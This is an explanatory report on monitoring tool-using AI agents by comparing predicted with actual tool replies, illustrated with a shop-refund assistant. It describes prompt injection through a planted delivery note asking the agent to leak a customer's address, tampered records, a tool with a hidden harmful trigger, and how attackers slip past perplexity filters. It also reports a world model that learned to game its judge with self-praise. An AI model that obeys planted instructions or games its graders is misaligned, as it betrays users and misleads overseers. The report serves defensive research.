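# Monitoring tool-using AI agents by comparing predicted and actual environment feedback

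## What does it mean to monitor an agent by comparing predicted and actual feedback?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results, and uses them to choose its next step. The tools may be a company database, a web browser or a computer's command line. Since every step builds on earlier results, one false or malicious result can make the rest of the run go wrong. A possible safeguard is to predict a tool's result before it arrives and raise an alarm if the actual result differs too much. Automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, has used checks of this kind for decades. Language models extend the idea to tools whose behaviour has no formal description, because they can draft an expected reply to almost any call.

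### The loop, in a shop

Suppose an AI model handles customers' questions for an online shop. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model can't access the shop's records directly, so it writes a call to the tool `get_order` with 4417 as the argument. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the record: status delivered, a kettle at $38, a mug at $9.50, and a payment of $47.50. The model reads the record, determines that the refund policy covers the kettle, and calls a second tool, `issue_refund`.

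*AgentArmor* (2025), which proposes a defence for such agents, breaks the loop into five steps. The model receives the developer's and the user's prompts, may write out some reasoning, and generates a tool call with its parameters. The tool then executes, and its output is added to the model's context. The cycle repeats from the reasoning step. The tool call is the agent's action, and the tool's output is the observation, whether it is a database record, a web page or the output of a command. *TraceAegis* (2025), a study of anomaly detection for agents, writes $a_i$ for the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ for the observation that followed it. The history before step $t$, written $h_t$, is the ordered list of all earlier pairs $(a_i, o_i)$. The full sequence for one run is the trajectory.

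A world model predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, so that $\hat{o}_t = M(h_t, a_t)$. Planning researchers have long used a stricter kind of model. For example, *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) uses a successor function, which takes the state of the world and an action and returns the next state. The shop assistant sees only text, never the state of the shop's database, so its world model has to predict text.

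A world model can't predict all of that text, since nothing in the conversation reveals that the kettle cost 38 dollars. But it can reasonably expect a record for order 4417 and no other, a status from a short list, positive prices, and a payment equal to the sum of those prices. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, extracted rules of this sort from the order database of a simulated shop that researchers use to test agents. They use the term "outcome contracts" for rules that a tool's result should always satisfy, whether learned from clean data or taken from a published schema. A contract predicts only a few properties of the reply. The history can support more specific predictions, for example that once the assistant has issued the refund, the next `get_order` on 4417 should show it.

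Surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual observations, under whatever measure one chooses. A surprise check is a monitor that compares the two after an action and raises an alarm if the mismatch is large. Some descriptions of agents include this comparison as a standard part. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) lists an evaluation and monitoring component alongside perception, memory, reasoning and action. This component compares predicted with actual outcomes and replans where necessary.

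### Why feedback is a weak point

When `get_order` returns a result, the assistant usually has nothing to compare it with. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build this limitation into their formal model in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. Their agent can look for contradictions within a tool's output and express doubt, but it can't verify the output independently or access the truth. They also point out that developers connect models to outside sources so that the models invent less, but deferring to those sources also exposes the agent to anyone who can alter them.

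Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, compare the agent with a fighter pilot. Physics constrained what the pilot's radar could show, so fooling it took stealth or jamming. Text has no such constraint and can contain any claim. They argue that a model can verify that a tool's description is well formed, but not what the tool actually does.

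Past experience with a tool can mislead an agent. An agent can only infer from repeated use that an outside tool is trustworthy, and *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that exploits this inference. The malicious tool keeps the interface of a benign one, behaves plausibly through several trial calls, and turns harmful only when a later call meets a hidden condition. In one case, a search tool turns harmful when asked to export data with cross-checking and citations switched off. A world model that had learned from the earlier calls would have learned to expect good behaviour.

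This problem has partial solutions. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a program that sends extra queries to the same service, chosen so that the answers must be consistent with each other if the service is working. This only works for services whose answers have some such structure. Prediction requires less of the service, because the expectation comes from outside it and needs no second query. But prediction is also a weaker check, because a world model can only predict what a call like this one normally returns, which doesn't establish what is true of order 4417.

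### Four reasons for an unexpected reply

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve someone other than its user. Schneier and Raghavan credit the programmer Simon Willison with identifying it in 2022, and trace it to the way language models take in trusted instructions and untrusted text through one channel. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the indirect form, in which the attacker writes into an email, a web page or a database record instead of the user's request. Suppose outside sellers can edit the delivery note in the shop's order records, and one of them adds a line telling the assistant to email the customer's address to a stranger. The tool still works correctly when it returns the note as written. The planted line may sit in the context for several steps before it affects anything.

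*Environment tampering* is deliberate alteration of tools, data or pages so that the agent receives false feedback. Zhan and colleagues describe a "Man-in-the-Tool", an adversary who changes what tools return but has no access to the model or its prompt. In the shop, someone switches the status of 4417 from delivered to lost, and the assistant refunds a parcel that arrived safely. Tampering can be hard to distinguish from injection, since an attacker can plant false search results through the same public channels as hidden instructions. A workable test is whether the text contains instructions to the agent (injection) or false facts (tampering).

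In a *silent tool failure*, which can happen without an attacker, the tool returns a wrong result in the normal format, with no error message. Dip and colleagues give the example of a catalogue service that receives a slightly misnamed filter, ignores it, and counts everything that meets the remaining condition. The reply contains a believable number and the web's standard code for success. Panthi and Abdelfattah mention cruder cases, such as a negative price or a saved copy of an error page that the agent reads as content. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faulty tools, creates these failures by asking for a corrupted version of a correct output that keeps the same fields and contains no error entry. In the shop assistant's case, `get_order` might ignore the order number and return the customer's latest purchase, a toaster, instead of the requested order.

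*Ordinary change* can also cause a mismatch between predicted and actual feedback. A parcel may move from shipped to delivered between two calls, or the shop may rename a field or raise a price. Zhan and colleagues kept such "content drift" out of their experiments by serving their agents frozen copies of tool responses, which a working shop cannot do.

All four can produce a mismatch, and each calls for a different response: disregard the planted instruction, stop trusting the tool, try the call another way, or correct the prediction. The size of the mismatch does not reveal which of the four caused it. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019), a survey of expectations in planning agents, gives the example of a vehicle that receives a command to move and stays put. It may be stuck in mud, or it may have a mechanical fault, in which case the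 agent's model of what "move" does has become wrong. A problem can also produce no mismatch. "Lost" is a normal status for an order, so the tampered record could pass a surprise check.

### Three comparisons, made at different moments

Two other kinds of monitor also compare an expectation with something else and are easy to mistake for a surprise check. They differ in what they compare and when they can intervene.

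| Check | What it compares | When it runs | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive guardrail | A forecast of an action's consequences with a safety rule | Before the action | Would this refund take the total above what the customer paid? |
| Surprise check | The predicted observation with the real one | After the action | Does the confirmation show a refund of 38 dollars on order 4417? |
| Action check | The action one would expect on this task with the one the agent proposes | Between proposal and execution | Why does a complaint about a kettle lead to an email containing the customer's address? |

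A predictive guardrail blocks or revises an action whose forecast consequences look harmful. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning agents that can refuse a user's task, distinguishes between checking whether an agent is breaking a rule now, for instance by standing in a forbidden zone, and checking whether its next few actions will break one. A predictive guardrail uses the second kind of check. Because it acts before the harm occurs, it can prevent the harm altogether, but there is no real observation yet to show whether the forecast is wrong. A monitor could use the same world model's forecast twice, checking it against the rules before the action and comparing it with the tool's reply afterwards.

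An action check examines the agent's behaviour rather than the tool's reply. Zhang and colleagues describe several. Task Shield checks whether a proposed action fits the user's objective. *AttriGuard* (2026) reruns the agent with the outside content's influence weakened, to find out what is driving each proposed call. Such checks may catch an injection that looked like an ordinary delivery note, because the problem appears in what the agent does next. They are much less useful against a falsified fact, such as a false report that a parcel was lost, because a good assistant would propose a refund if the report were true.

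Of the three checks, the surprise check has the least convenient timing. In the formal model of Zhang and colleagues, each turn of the loop both adds the tool's return to the agent's context and commits the action's effects to the outside world. A surprise check needs the return, which usually arrives after the effects have happened. This does no harm with `get_order`, since reading a record changes nothing. With `issue_refund`, the money has gone before the confirmation arrives, and an alarm can at best prompt someone to recover it. The problem is worse with the search tool that behaves normally until it receives an export request, because the harmful call may be the first one to behave unexpectedly.

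A surprise check can protect the agent's next decision. It applies at what Zhang and colleagues call the tool-return boundary, when new content has entered the context but the agent has not yet committed to its next action. The harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, can intervene slightly sooner because every reply passes through it on the way to the model. Dip and colleagues use the harness to withhold a result that fails certain checks. Panthi and Abdelfattah let the result through with a note identifying the rule it broke and other tools that might help, then let the agent decide what to do. Either approach suits attacks that enter through a read and do their damage through a later write. For example, the planted delivery note arrives with the `get_order` result, and the agent would need at least one more step to send the requested email.

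### Where the idea comes from

In classical planning, an action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which should hold after it. A system that monitors a plan checks the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next, and planning researchers call a failed check a discrepancy. Cox (2005), in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, described INTRO, an agent in a small game world that responded to anomalies by explaining them and setting itself new goals. When a creature screamed, INTRO attributed the scream to hunger and planned to feed the creature. Later researchers credit Cox (2007), a journal article of the same title, with the idea of immediate expectations, which are the expected effects of the action just executed. In 2015, Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila, in *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, extended the check from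 single actions to the course of the whole plan. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, explain that for immediate expectations their planner stored each action's effects in a list as it added the action to the plan.

Designers must choose how much of the environment's state an agent should predict and check. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe an agent that switches on a beacon, which an opponent later switches off. An agent that checks only the effects of its latest action will miss this change. Comparing the entire expected state with the entire observed state will catch it, but will also make the agent stop to reconsider when it observes an unexpected patch of mud far from its route. Some planners therefore check only the accumulated effects of their own actions, while others predict a range for a quantity such as fuel and ignore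 any variation within that range.

Software engineering has a similar check, called design by contract. Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) set out guidelines for making programs more reliable. In Eiffel Software's documentation for its programming language, a contract has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before requesting a service, and a postcondition, which the service must then deliver. Panthi and Abdelfattah place their outcome contracts in this tradition, but they infer the rules from past results because writing them by hand takes a lot of work.

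Planners and contracts mostly use conditions that either hold or fail, such as a beacon being on. But two versions of an order record can differ in a timestamp, the wording of a delivery note or the price of a kettle, and a monitor that compares text has to determine which of those differences should raise an alarm.

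## How accurately can language models predict what tools, web pages and terminals will return?

A mismatch between the predicted and actual reply is a useful warning only if such predictions are usually right. Researchers have measured how good these predictions are, but mostly for models meant to replace real websites and terminals while agents train, or to help an agent compare actions before taking one. The scores therefore measure how well a model imitates the environment, and a good imitation can still differ from the real reply in the one detail a monitor needs, such as the amount of a refund.

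### Training a model to imitate seven environments

The broadest of these efforts comes from the team behind the Qwen language models. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two world models, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. Their task is the one defined in the previous section, with a system prompt $c$ as an extra input:

$$\hat{o}_t = M(c, h_t, a_t)$$

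The prediction target is the real observation $o_t$. The system prompt describes the task and the available tools. It can also contain example exchanges, the environment's starting state, and instructions on how the simulation should behave. For a terminal, the starting state might list the operating system, the installed packages and the free disk space. These details rule out many replies, so a monitor would predict better if its operator supplied them.

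The models cover seven domains. Four are text-based: web search, terminals, software engineering, and tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The other three are Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers, for which the models predict an outline of the elements on the screen rather than an image.

In the first of three training stages, Zuo and colleagues continued a language model's ordinary training, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), on recorded exchanges between agents and environments. They added texts on law, medicine, finance, industrial control and other fields, because imitating a hospital's information system, for example, requires some medical knowledge. Many tool replies only repeat the request, so a model learns little from them. The team therefore measured how many words each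 reply shared with the action before it. They trained on only 5% of the tokens in replies that almost entirely repeated the action, and on all the tokens in replies that added new content.

The second stage taught the model to reason before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three attempts, with reasoning, at each of 10,250 predictions, and a separate judge model picked the best attempt for each. The team kept the 7,094 selected attempts that passed a quality threshold.

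The third stage was reinforcement learning, which trained the model to make predictions that earn a high reward. A judge model's grades made up nine tenths of the reward, and the rest came from small programs that checked facts with a right or wrong answer. The model learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge gave such text higher marks. The team reduced the problem with the checking programs and stricter rules for the judge. A predictor that leans towards reporting success would be a poor reference for a monitor meant to spot false reports of success.

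### AgentWorldBench and its scores

To test the result, Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 samples. They recorded what real environments returned as agents running on five strong models worked through tasks from nine existing benchmarks. Each sample contains the history, the next action and the environment's actual response. In the text domains, the team took the first and last turns of each run and three from the middle, then kept a random half of all samples. In the graphical domains, they chose harder turns because predicting the result of typing into a box is trivial. The mix of turns therefore differs from what a monitor would see over a whole run.

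GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real reply and gives it one to five points on each of five dimensions:

- *Format*: does the reply follow the conventions of the tool?
- *Factuality*: are the stated facts correct?
- *Consistency*: does it agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- *Realism*: does it behave as the real environment did?
- *Quality*: is it complete without being padded?

The final score is the average of the five, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were right. The score also depends on which model is the judge. The three judge models tested ranked the world models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), but Gemini 3 Flash consistently gave higher scores than GPT-5.2.

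| Domain | What the model must predict | Share of samples | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | A tool's response, such as a database record | 13.2% | 70.10 (GPT-5.4) |
| Search | Search results and page contents | 21.1% | 37.82 (Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B) |
| Terminal | The text on the terminal screen | 16.3% | 59.18 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Software engineering | File contents, edits and program output | 21.8% | 68.49 (Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B) |
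| Android | The elements on the next screen | 9.2% | 61.74 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Web | The next page in the browser | 9.2% | 54.66 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Desktop | The state of windows and applications | 9.2% | 70.20 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest overall average, 58.71, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.80, neither of which was specially trained for the task. The averages of these three models differed by less than one point, compared with more than 30 points between environments. Search results are hard to predict because the web changes constantly. The judge also requires a prediction to match the facts and sources in the real results exactly, and a model without web access can't look them up.

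Specialised training helped the smaller model more, raising its score from 47.73 to 56.39, while the larger model's score rose from 54.74 to 58.71. Some of the benefit carries over between environments. In a separate experiment, running the reinforcement stage on terminal data alone raised scores by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in search and 5.0 on MCP tools. This is encouraging for monitoring tools that the world model has never seen.

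All three judges scored factuality lowest and format and consistency highest. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, the largest relative gain of any dimension, but it remained the lowest score.

Zuo and colleagues also wrote programs that each check a prediction for one specific property, so these results are pass rates. GPT-5.4 passed 72.93% of the checks, Claude Opus 4.6 70.72%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67.57% and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model 67.12%. One group of checks covers commands that must fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another covers replies that depend on a change several turns back, such as the contents of a file the agent edited earlier. In the terminal domain, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 88.7% of the failures. On replies that depended on earlier changes, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only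 56.1% of the checks. A monitor would need to predict both kinds of result, and the second kind matters more as a run gets longer.

### Which parts of a reply have only one right answer

AgentWorldBench does not require a model to reproduce every character of a real reply, which no model could do. For terminals, the judge's instructions divide a reply's content into three types.

*Deterministic content* follows from the action and the session so far. Examples are the output of an `echo` command, the result of a calculation, and the contents of a file the agent wrote earlier. *Pre-existing environment content* existed before the run, such as the version number of an installed program or the contents of a file the agent has never opened. *Runtime metadata* consists of values the system generates during the run, such as timestamps, process numbers and session tokens.

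The judge requires an exact match only for deterministic content. For the other two types, it checks that the format is right and the value is plausible, because the world model's input lacks the information needed to predict the exact value. For example, if the model predicts process number 42731 and the real one is 18204, more skill would not have prevented the error.

In the shop from the previous section, the kettle's price is pre-existing content when the assistant first reads order 4417, and any plausible price is an acceptable prediction. On a second reading the price is deterministic, provided nobody has edited the record since the first. The time stamped on the refund is runtime metadata. An attacker who changes the price between the two readings therefore contradicts a specific prediction, while one who changes it before the first reading alters something the world model could never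 have predicted.

The criteria for a match also vary by domain. For MCP tools, the judge requires identifiers, public names, error messages and the results of running code to match exactly, but it allows counts and measurements to vary within reason. That tolerance suits a weather service but would be too loose for payments.

Language models cannot in practice predict some deterministic content. Zuo and colleagues found that their model correctly predicted a file's size, 53 bytes, by counting its characters one at a time in its reasoning. But the model could not compute the output of a program that drew random numbers from a fixed seed, even though such a seed always produces the same numbers. It identified this limit and produced output in the right format without computing the values. A monitor that required an exact match in such a case would flag a normal reply.

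### Later scores, with recorded runs to consult

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports higher scores on four of the seven domains, using the same judge and scoring rules and no further training. Its system, Trace2Env, first turns recorded runs from an environment into a "worldbook", which lists the possible actions, the kinds of state the environment can have, rules that seem to hold, and many of the original replies word for word. A language model then simulates the environment. At each step it looks up relevant entries, consults a running record of what has changed in the session, and proposes a reply and any lasting changes. Ordinary software checks the changes before adding them to the record.

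The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, beside the best scores from the original benchmark.

| Domain | Best original score | Trace2Env | Format | Factuality | Consistency | Realism | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 59.18 | 65.42 | 80.7 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | 70.59 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| Android | 61.74 | 65.10 | 93.2 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 51.9 |
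| Web | 54.66 | 59.55 | 93.8 | 43.6 | 51.6 | 65.0 | 43.8 |

The breakdown is more useful for monitoring than the totals. On web pages, the system scored 93.8 for format and 43.6 for factuality, so it predicted what kind of page would come back much better than what the page would contain. For a monitor built on these predictions, a page in the wrong format would be good grounds for suspicion, but an unexpected price would be only weak grounds.

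Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks. The worldbook raised the score by 17.86 points on the 42 terminal samples whose tasks also appeared in the recorded runs, but by only 3.69 points on the other 312. With a second underlying model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the gain on unfamiliar terminal tasks was only 0.61 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A company that monitors the same few tools every day could still benefit from familiarity. Long and colleagues also found that the recorded replies mattered more than the rules extracted from them. On terminals, adding the replies to a list of actions and states raised the score by 2.45 points, while adding only the rules did not raise it.

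Trace2Env was built for cases where the real environment is no longer available. A monitor's task is easier because it receives the actual reply after every prediction. Long and colleagues mention another system, WorldEvolver, which revises its rules when its predictions differ from the actual replies. This approach would need care in a monitor, because a system that learns from every mismatch could also learn to predict tampered replies.

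Better predictions also take more time and money. On terminals, Trace2Env made five model calls per prediction, which took 38 seconds and cost about 19 cents. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol directly took 26 seconds and cost about 4 cents. Checking a run of 12 commands with Trace2Env would therefore cost more than two dollars.

### Web pages: from whole pages to changes

Two years earlier, models could barely predict web pages. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of the time a web page, an action and two possible next pages. One was the real result, and the other was a similar-looking page from elsewhere in the same run. The models picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average, which was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing and far worse than humans.

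Chae and colleagues noted that training a model to write out the whole next page mostly trains it to copy, because an action such as clicking on a menu changes only a few elements. Pages are also long, averaging about 4,000 tokens even in outline form. The researchers therefore matched the elements of each page with those of the next, listed what had been added, deleted or updated, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. They then trained their world model to predict this description.

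*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this approach but produces complete pages, so that an agent can practise on imagined websites. Its world model first predicts the changes, then applies them to the current page. This division would also suit a monitor, because it separates what an action should change from everything it should leave alone. An unexplained change to something that should have stayed the same is easy to identify.

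*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) drops the fixed target and lets the world model describe the next page in any way. A judge model reads the description, without seeing the action or the current page, and picks the real result from two candidates. The world model earns its main reward when the judge picks correctly. The wrong candidate is a page that a different action would have produced from the same starting page. To get these pairs, the researchers merged 2,839 recorded runs wherever they passed through the same page, which gave 7,730 points where different runs had taken different actions.

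On held-out pairs, the judge picked the right page 80.80% of the time using the new model's descriptions. With descriptions from a model trained on the same data to write out the full page, its accuracy was 47.77%, slightly below chance. Both models started from the same base, so the difference comes from the training objective. With descriptions from two existing web world models, WebDreamer and WebWorld, the judge's accuracy was 74.51% and 70.17%. The new model also outperformed both when the researchers replaced the judge with models that had not been used in training.

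The 54.75% and 80.80% scores come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure two years of progress. In the 2024 test, the models chose between the pages themselves, and the wrong pages came from a different source than in the later test. The choice of wrong pages matters most for monitoring. A model that can tell the result of one click from the result of another may help a monitor notice that an agent has landed somewhere unexpected. But a tampered page is usually the right page with one thing altered, and none of these experiments tested whether models can tell those two apart.

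### Commands: the predictable frame and the unpredictable values

The best evidence on predicting terminal output comes from work on honeypots, decoy computers that keep attackers busy while defenders watch. A honeypot that predicts a command's output doesn't have to run the command. For *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) generated commands for 86 Linux utilities and ran each one on a virtual machine that they reset afterwards. They recorded the printed output, any error messages, the exit status and the changes to files and settings. They then trained CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, on this data and tested it on 357 commands from honeypot logs.

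CodeT5 predicted the result exactly in 45.7% of cases. Removing training commands with many redundant arguments raised this to 48.2%. GPT-4.1 mini, which was given a description of the machine but was not trained for the task, reached 24.7%. Cowrie, a widely used rule-based honeypot, reached 16.5%. The models are small or older, so these figures are not an upper limit on the accuracy possible today.

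Even so, the test was lenient. Ragsdale and Boppana replaced every number with a marker before comparing answers, so a file size of 128 bytes matches one of 4,096. The markers preserve only whether a number is repeated and where. This is reasonable for a decoy, but a monitor using this method would accept a refund of $380 in place of $38, unless the original figure also appeared elsewhere in the reply.

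Hidden changes were scored separately. Deleting a file usually prints nothing, but it determines what happens when someone later tries to open the file. If a world model misses a silent change like this, its prediction won't match the environment's reply later, even though that reply is correct. The overlap between the predicted and actual lists of changes was 0.578 out of 1, or 0.631 with the filtered training data.

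In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (November 2026), Ragsdale and Boppana separated the fixed parts of command output from the variable ones by extracting recurring headings and phrases from 18.7 million recorded outputs. Their system picks a suitable template, copies its fixed text, and has a language model fill the gaps. Averaged over five small models, the similarity between predicted and real output rose from 0.789 to 0.808, where 1 means identical.

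They then scored the gaps alone, using the real output to choose the best template for each case. Similarity was 0.860 where the gaps totaled no more than 16 characters and 0.510 where they exceeded 256. Outputs with more than 75% fixed text had higher similarity for the complete reply than those with 25 to 50% (0.949 versus 0.909), but lower similarity within the gaps (0.797 versus 0.865). Fixed text is easy to predict and makes up much of a reply, so a prediction can score high even if the gaps contain a false balance or a wrong file name.

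Both studies tested single commands with no earlier session. In that respect, their outputs are easier to predict than those in AgentWorldBench's terminal samples, which can depend on dozens of earlier steps.

### Function calls: the most favourable case

Predictions are most accurate for tools that take a few named arguments and return short structured records. Long and colleagues tested simulated versions of three such services, a dietary-planning platform, an online shop and an employee-benefits portal. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.67 on the dietary platform, 77.32 on the shop and 88.89 on the benefits portal. With a worldbook, the scores were 87.43, 85.36 and 98.11, respectively.

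The shop is relevant here because its tools handle carts and stock much as the kettle shop's tools handle orders. Its worldbook, built from three recorded runs containing 55 exchanges, raised factuality from 64.6 to 78.3. Pasting the five most similar recorded exchanges into the prompt was simpler and did slightly better overall, with a total score of 86.07. If this holds for real services, a modest log of ordinary calls may be enough to improve a monitor's predictions considerably. However, the test covered only 84 replies from 15 runs, and the simulated shop had no outside sellers, software updates or outages.

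Researchers studying function calls have more often measured whether prediction improves an agent's performance than how accurate the predictions are. Zuo and colleagues cite DyMo, a 2025 method, as evidence that learning to predict the next state improves an agent's performance on interactive tasks. That result supports using prediction in training, but it doesn't include an error rate for the predictions, which a monitor's designer would need.

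### What a monitor can take from a simulation

A simulation can be convincing throughout and still be wrong. Long and colleagues had an agent play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, simulated by a language model with an ordinary prompt. The agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated games, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. In one case, the agent tried to set down a box of tissues with `put`, a command the real game does not support. The simulator reported success, and its later responses remained consistent with that error for the rest of the game. With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent won 88% of the simulated games, and 85% succeeded on replay.

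A surprise check would not drift this far, because the real reply replaces the prediction at every step. But the original error would still cause a false alarm. The world model would predict that the box was on the shelf, the game would correctly reply that nothing had happened, and the monitor would flag that reply.

Zuo and colleagues measured something close to what a surprise check does. They looked for steps where an agent working in a terminal had stated in its reasoning what it expected to happen, and counted the prediction as correct if its meaning agreed with the real result. The agent's predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before world-model training and 78.3% afterwards. They may have been easier than average, because the agent chose when to make them. Even at 78.3% accuracy, if errors were independent, a monitor that stopped the agent at every mismatch would interrupt about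 91% of harmless runs with ten such predictions, and users would soon turn it off.

A designer can respond by checking less. The evidence supports fairly firm expectations about a reply's format, whether a command should fail, and facts that the session has recently established. It supports much weaker expectations about search results, unseen files and long stretches of variable text. A monitor can also skip writing out a prediction and instead measure surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gave to the text that arrived. The scores above don't test this method directly. The benchmarks also don't include replies that someone has tampered with, so they can help estimate how often a monitor would be wrong about normal feedback, but not how often it would catch an attack.

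## How is a wrong prediction turned into a surprise score and an alarm?

A surprise check needs a score for how far a reply departs from the prediction, and a rule for when the score is high enough to raise an alarm. A score averaged over a whole order record can hide a planted sentence, and a rule that waits for several surprising replies may raise the alarm after the refund has gone out.

### Surprisal of the text that arrived

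To measure surprisal, a monitor feeds the real reply to a language model and reads off the probability the model gave each token just before that token appeared. For a reply $o_t$ made up of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the surprisal of token $x_j$ is

$$s_j = -\log P(x_j \mid h_t, a_t, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.37 has a surprisal of 1 nat, and one with probability 0.018 has a surprisal of 4. The simplest score for the whole reply is the mean:

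$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Perplexity, a common measure in language modelling, is the exponential of this mean. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used it to filter prompts, because attackers were using optimisation programs to produce strings that made a model misbehave, and these strings looked very unlike normal text. A variant slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text and keeps the highest mean it finds:

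$$s_{\text{win}} = \max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} s_j$$

The filter based on the overall mean and the windowed filter both caught all the optimised prompts in the original test. When the attacker also optimised for low perplexity, the prompts almost always got past the first filter, but got past the windowed one less often. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applied the same filters to text an attacker might control, such as an email the agent retrieves. A window of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms, compared with 10 in the earlier work.

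These filters measure how unusual a text is by itself. In a surprise check, the model also sees the history and the tool call, so an ordinary sentence can be surprising because it doesn't belong in an order record.

### A planted note and a changed price

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the `get_order` reply for order 4417 has 400 tokens, each with a surprisal of 1.0 nat. An outside seller then adds a 25-token instruction to the delivery note, and each of its tokens has a surprisal of 4.0 nats. The mean becomes

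$$\frac{400 \times 1.0 + 25 \times 4.0}{425} \approx 1.18$$

A rise from 1.0 to 1.18 could easily be normal variation between orders. A 25-token window over the instruction has a mean of 4.0, which stands out. A 100-token window has a mean of only 1.75 because three quarters of it is ordinary text.

In real records, surprise varies more from token to token than this. Brackets and field names add almost none, while a tracking link can add several nats per token. The Gemini study warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false alarms. Shorter windows detect shorter insertions, but they also react more strongly to every link. Assuming 4.0 nats throughout is also generous, because a fluent sentence becomes easier to predict after its first few words.

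Suppose an attacker leaves out the instruction and instead changes the kettle's price from $38 to $78. Assume each digit is one token and the predictor has never seen the price. It might give the true digit, 3, a probability of 0.14 and the false digit, 7, a probability of 0.10. Their surprisals are 1.97 and 2.30 nats, a difference that changes the mean over 400 tokens by less than 0.001 nats. Checking the digit's surprisal on its own doesn't help much either, because a threshold low enough to catch the false price would also flag many true ones. The payment of $47.50 further down could expose the change, since the items would now add up to $87.50, but the attacker could edit that line too.

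The false digit is easier to detect if the agent has already read the order once. The predictor might then give the true digit a probability of 0.98 and the false one 0.001, for surprisals of 0.02 and 6.91 nats. But if the other 399 tokens each stay at 1.0 nat, the altered reply has a mean surprisal of only 1.01 nats, and its highest 25-token window averages 1.24. To catch this change reliably, the monitor has to score the price separately.

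Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested something very close to this example. They altered replies from a tool called `get_order_details` in a simulated retail service and had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, score each reply twice. The score $S_0$ is the mean surprisal when the model sees only the tool's schema, the published description of its format. The score $S_1$ is the mean when the model also sees the conversation and all earlier tool replies. The difference shows what the history adds:

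$$G = S_1 - S_0$$

For genuine replies, $G$ was negative in all 53 tasks, so the history always made the reply easier to predict. Replacing the customer's payment identifier with a well-formed one that did not belong to that customer raised $G$ in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had appeared earlier in the run, and in none of the 6 where it had not. A false order status, chosen from the seven values the shop allows, raised $G$ in 26 of 46 cases, which is close to chance. The customer had usually described the order's condition in ordinary prose, so detecting the contradiction required understanding that description rather than matching an earlier value.

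An error message in place of the record was much easier to notice. It raised $S_0$ in all 53 tasks and made the next reply, which was normal, harder to predict in all 51 tasks that had one. Neither kind of false value had a consistent effect on later replies.

These counts are not detection rates, because Xu and colleagues compared every altered reply with an untouched copy of the same reply. That comparison can reveal a rise in surprise of only 0.01 nats. A deployed monitor has no untouched copy, so it has to distinguish the same small rise from the ordinary variation between orders.

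### Allowing for expected uncertainty

A tracking number is surprising every time, and a monitor can correct for this. The entropy of the model's distribution is the surprisal the model should expect at that position on average:

$$H_j = -\sum_v P_j(v) \log P_j(v)$$

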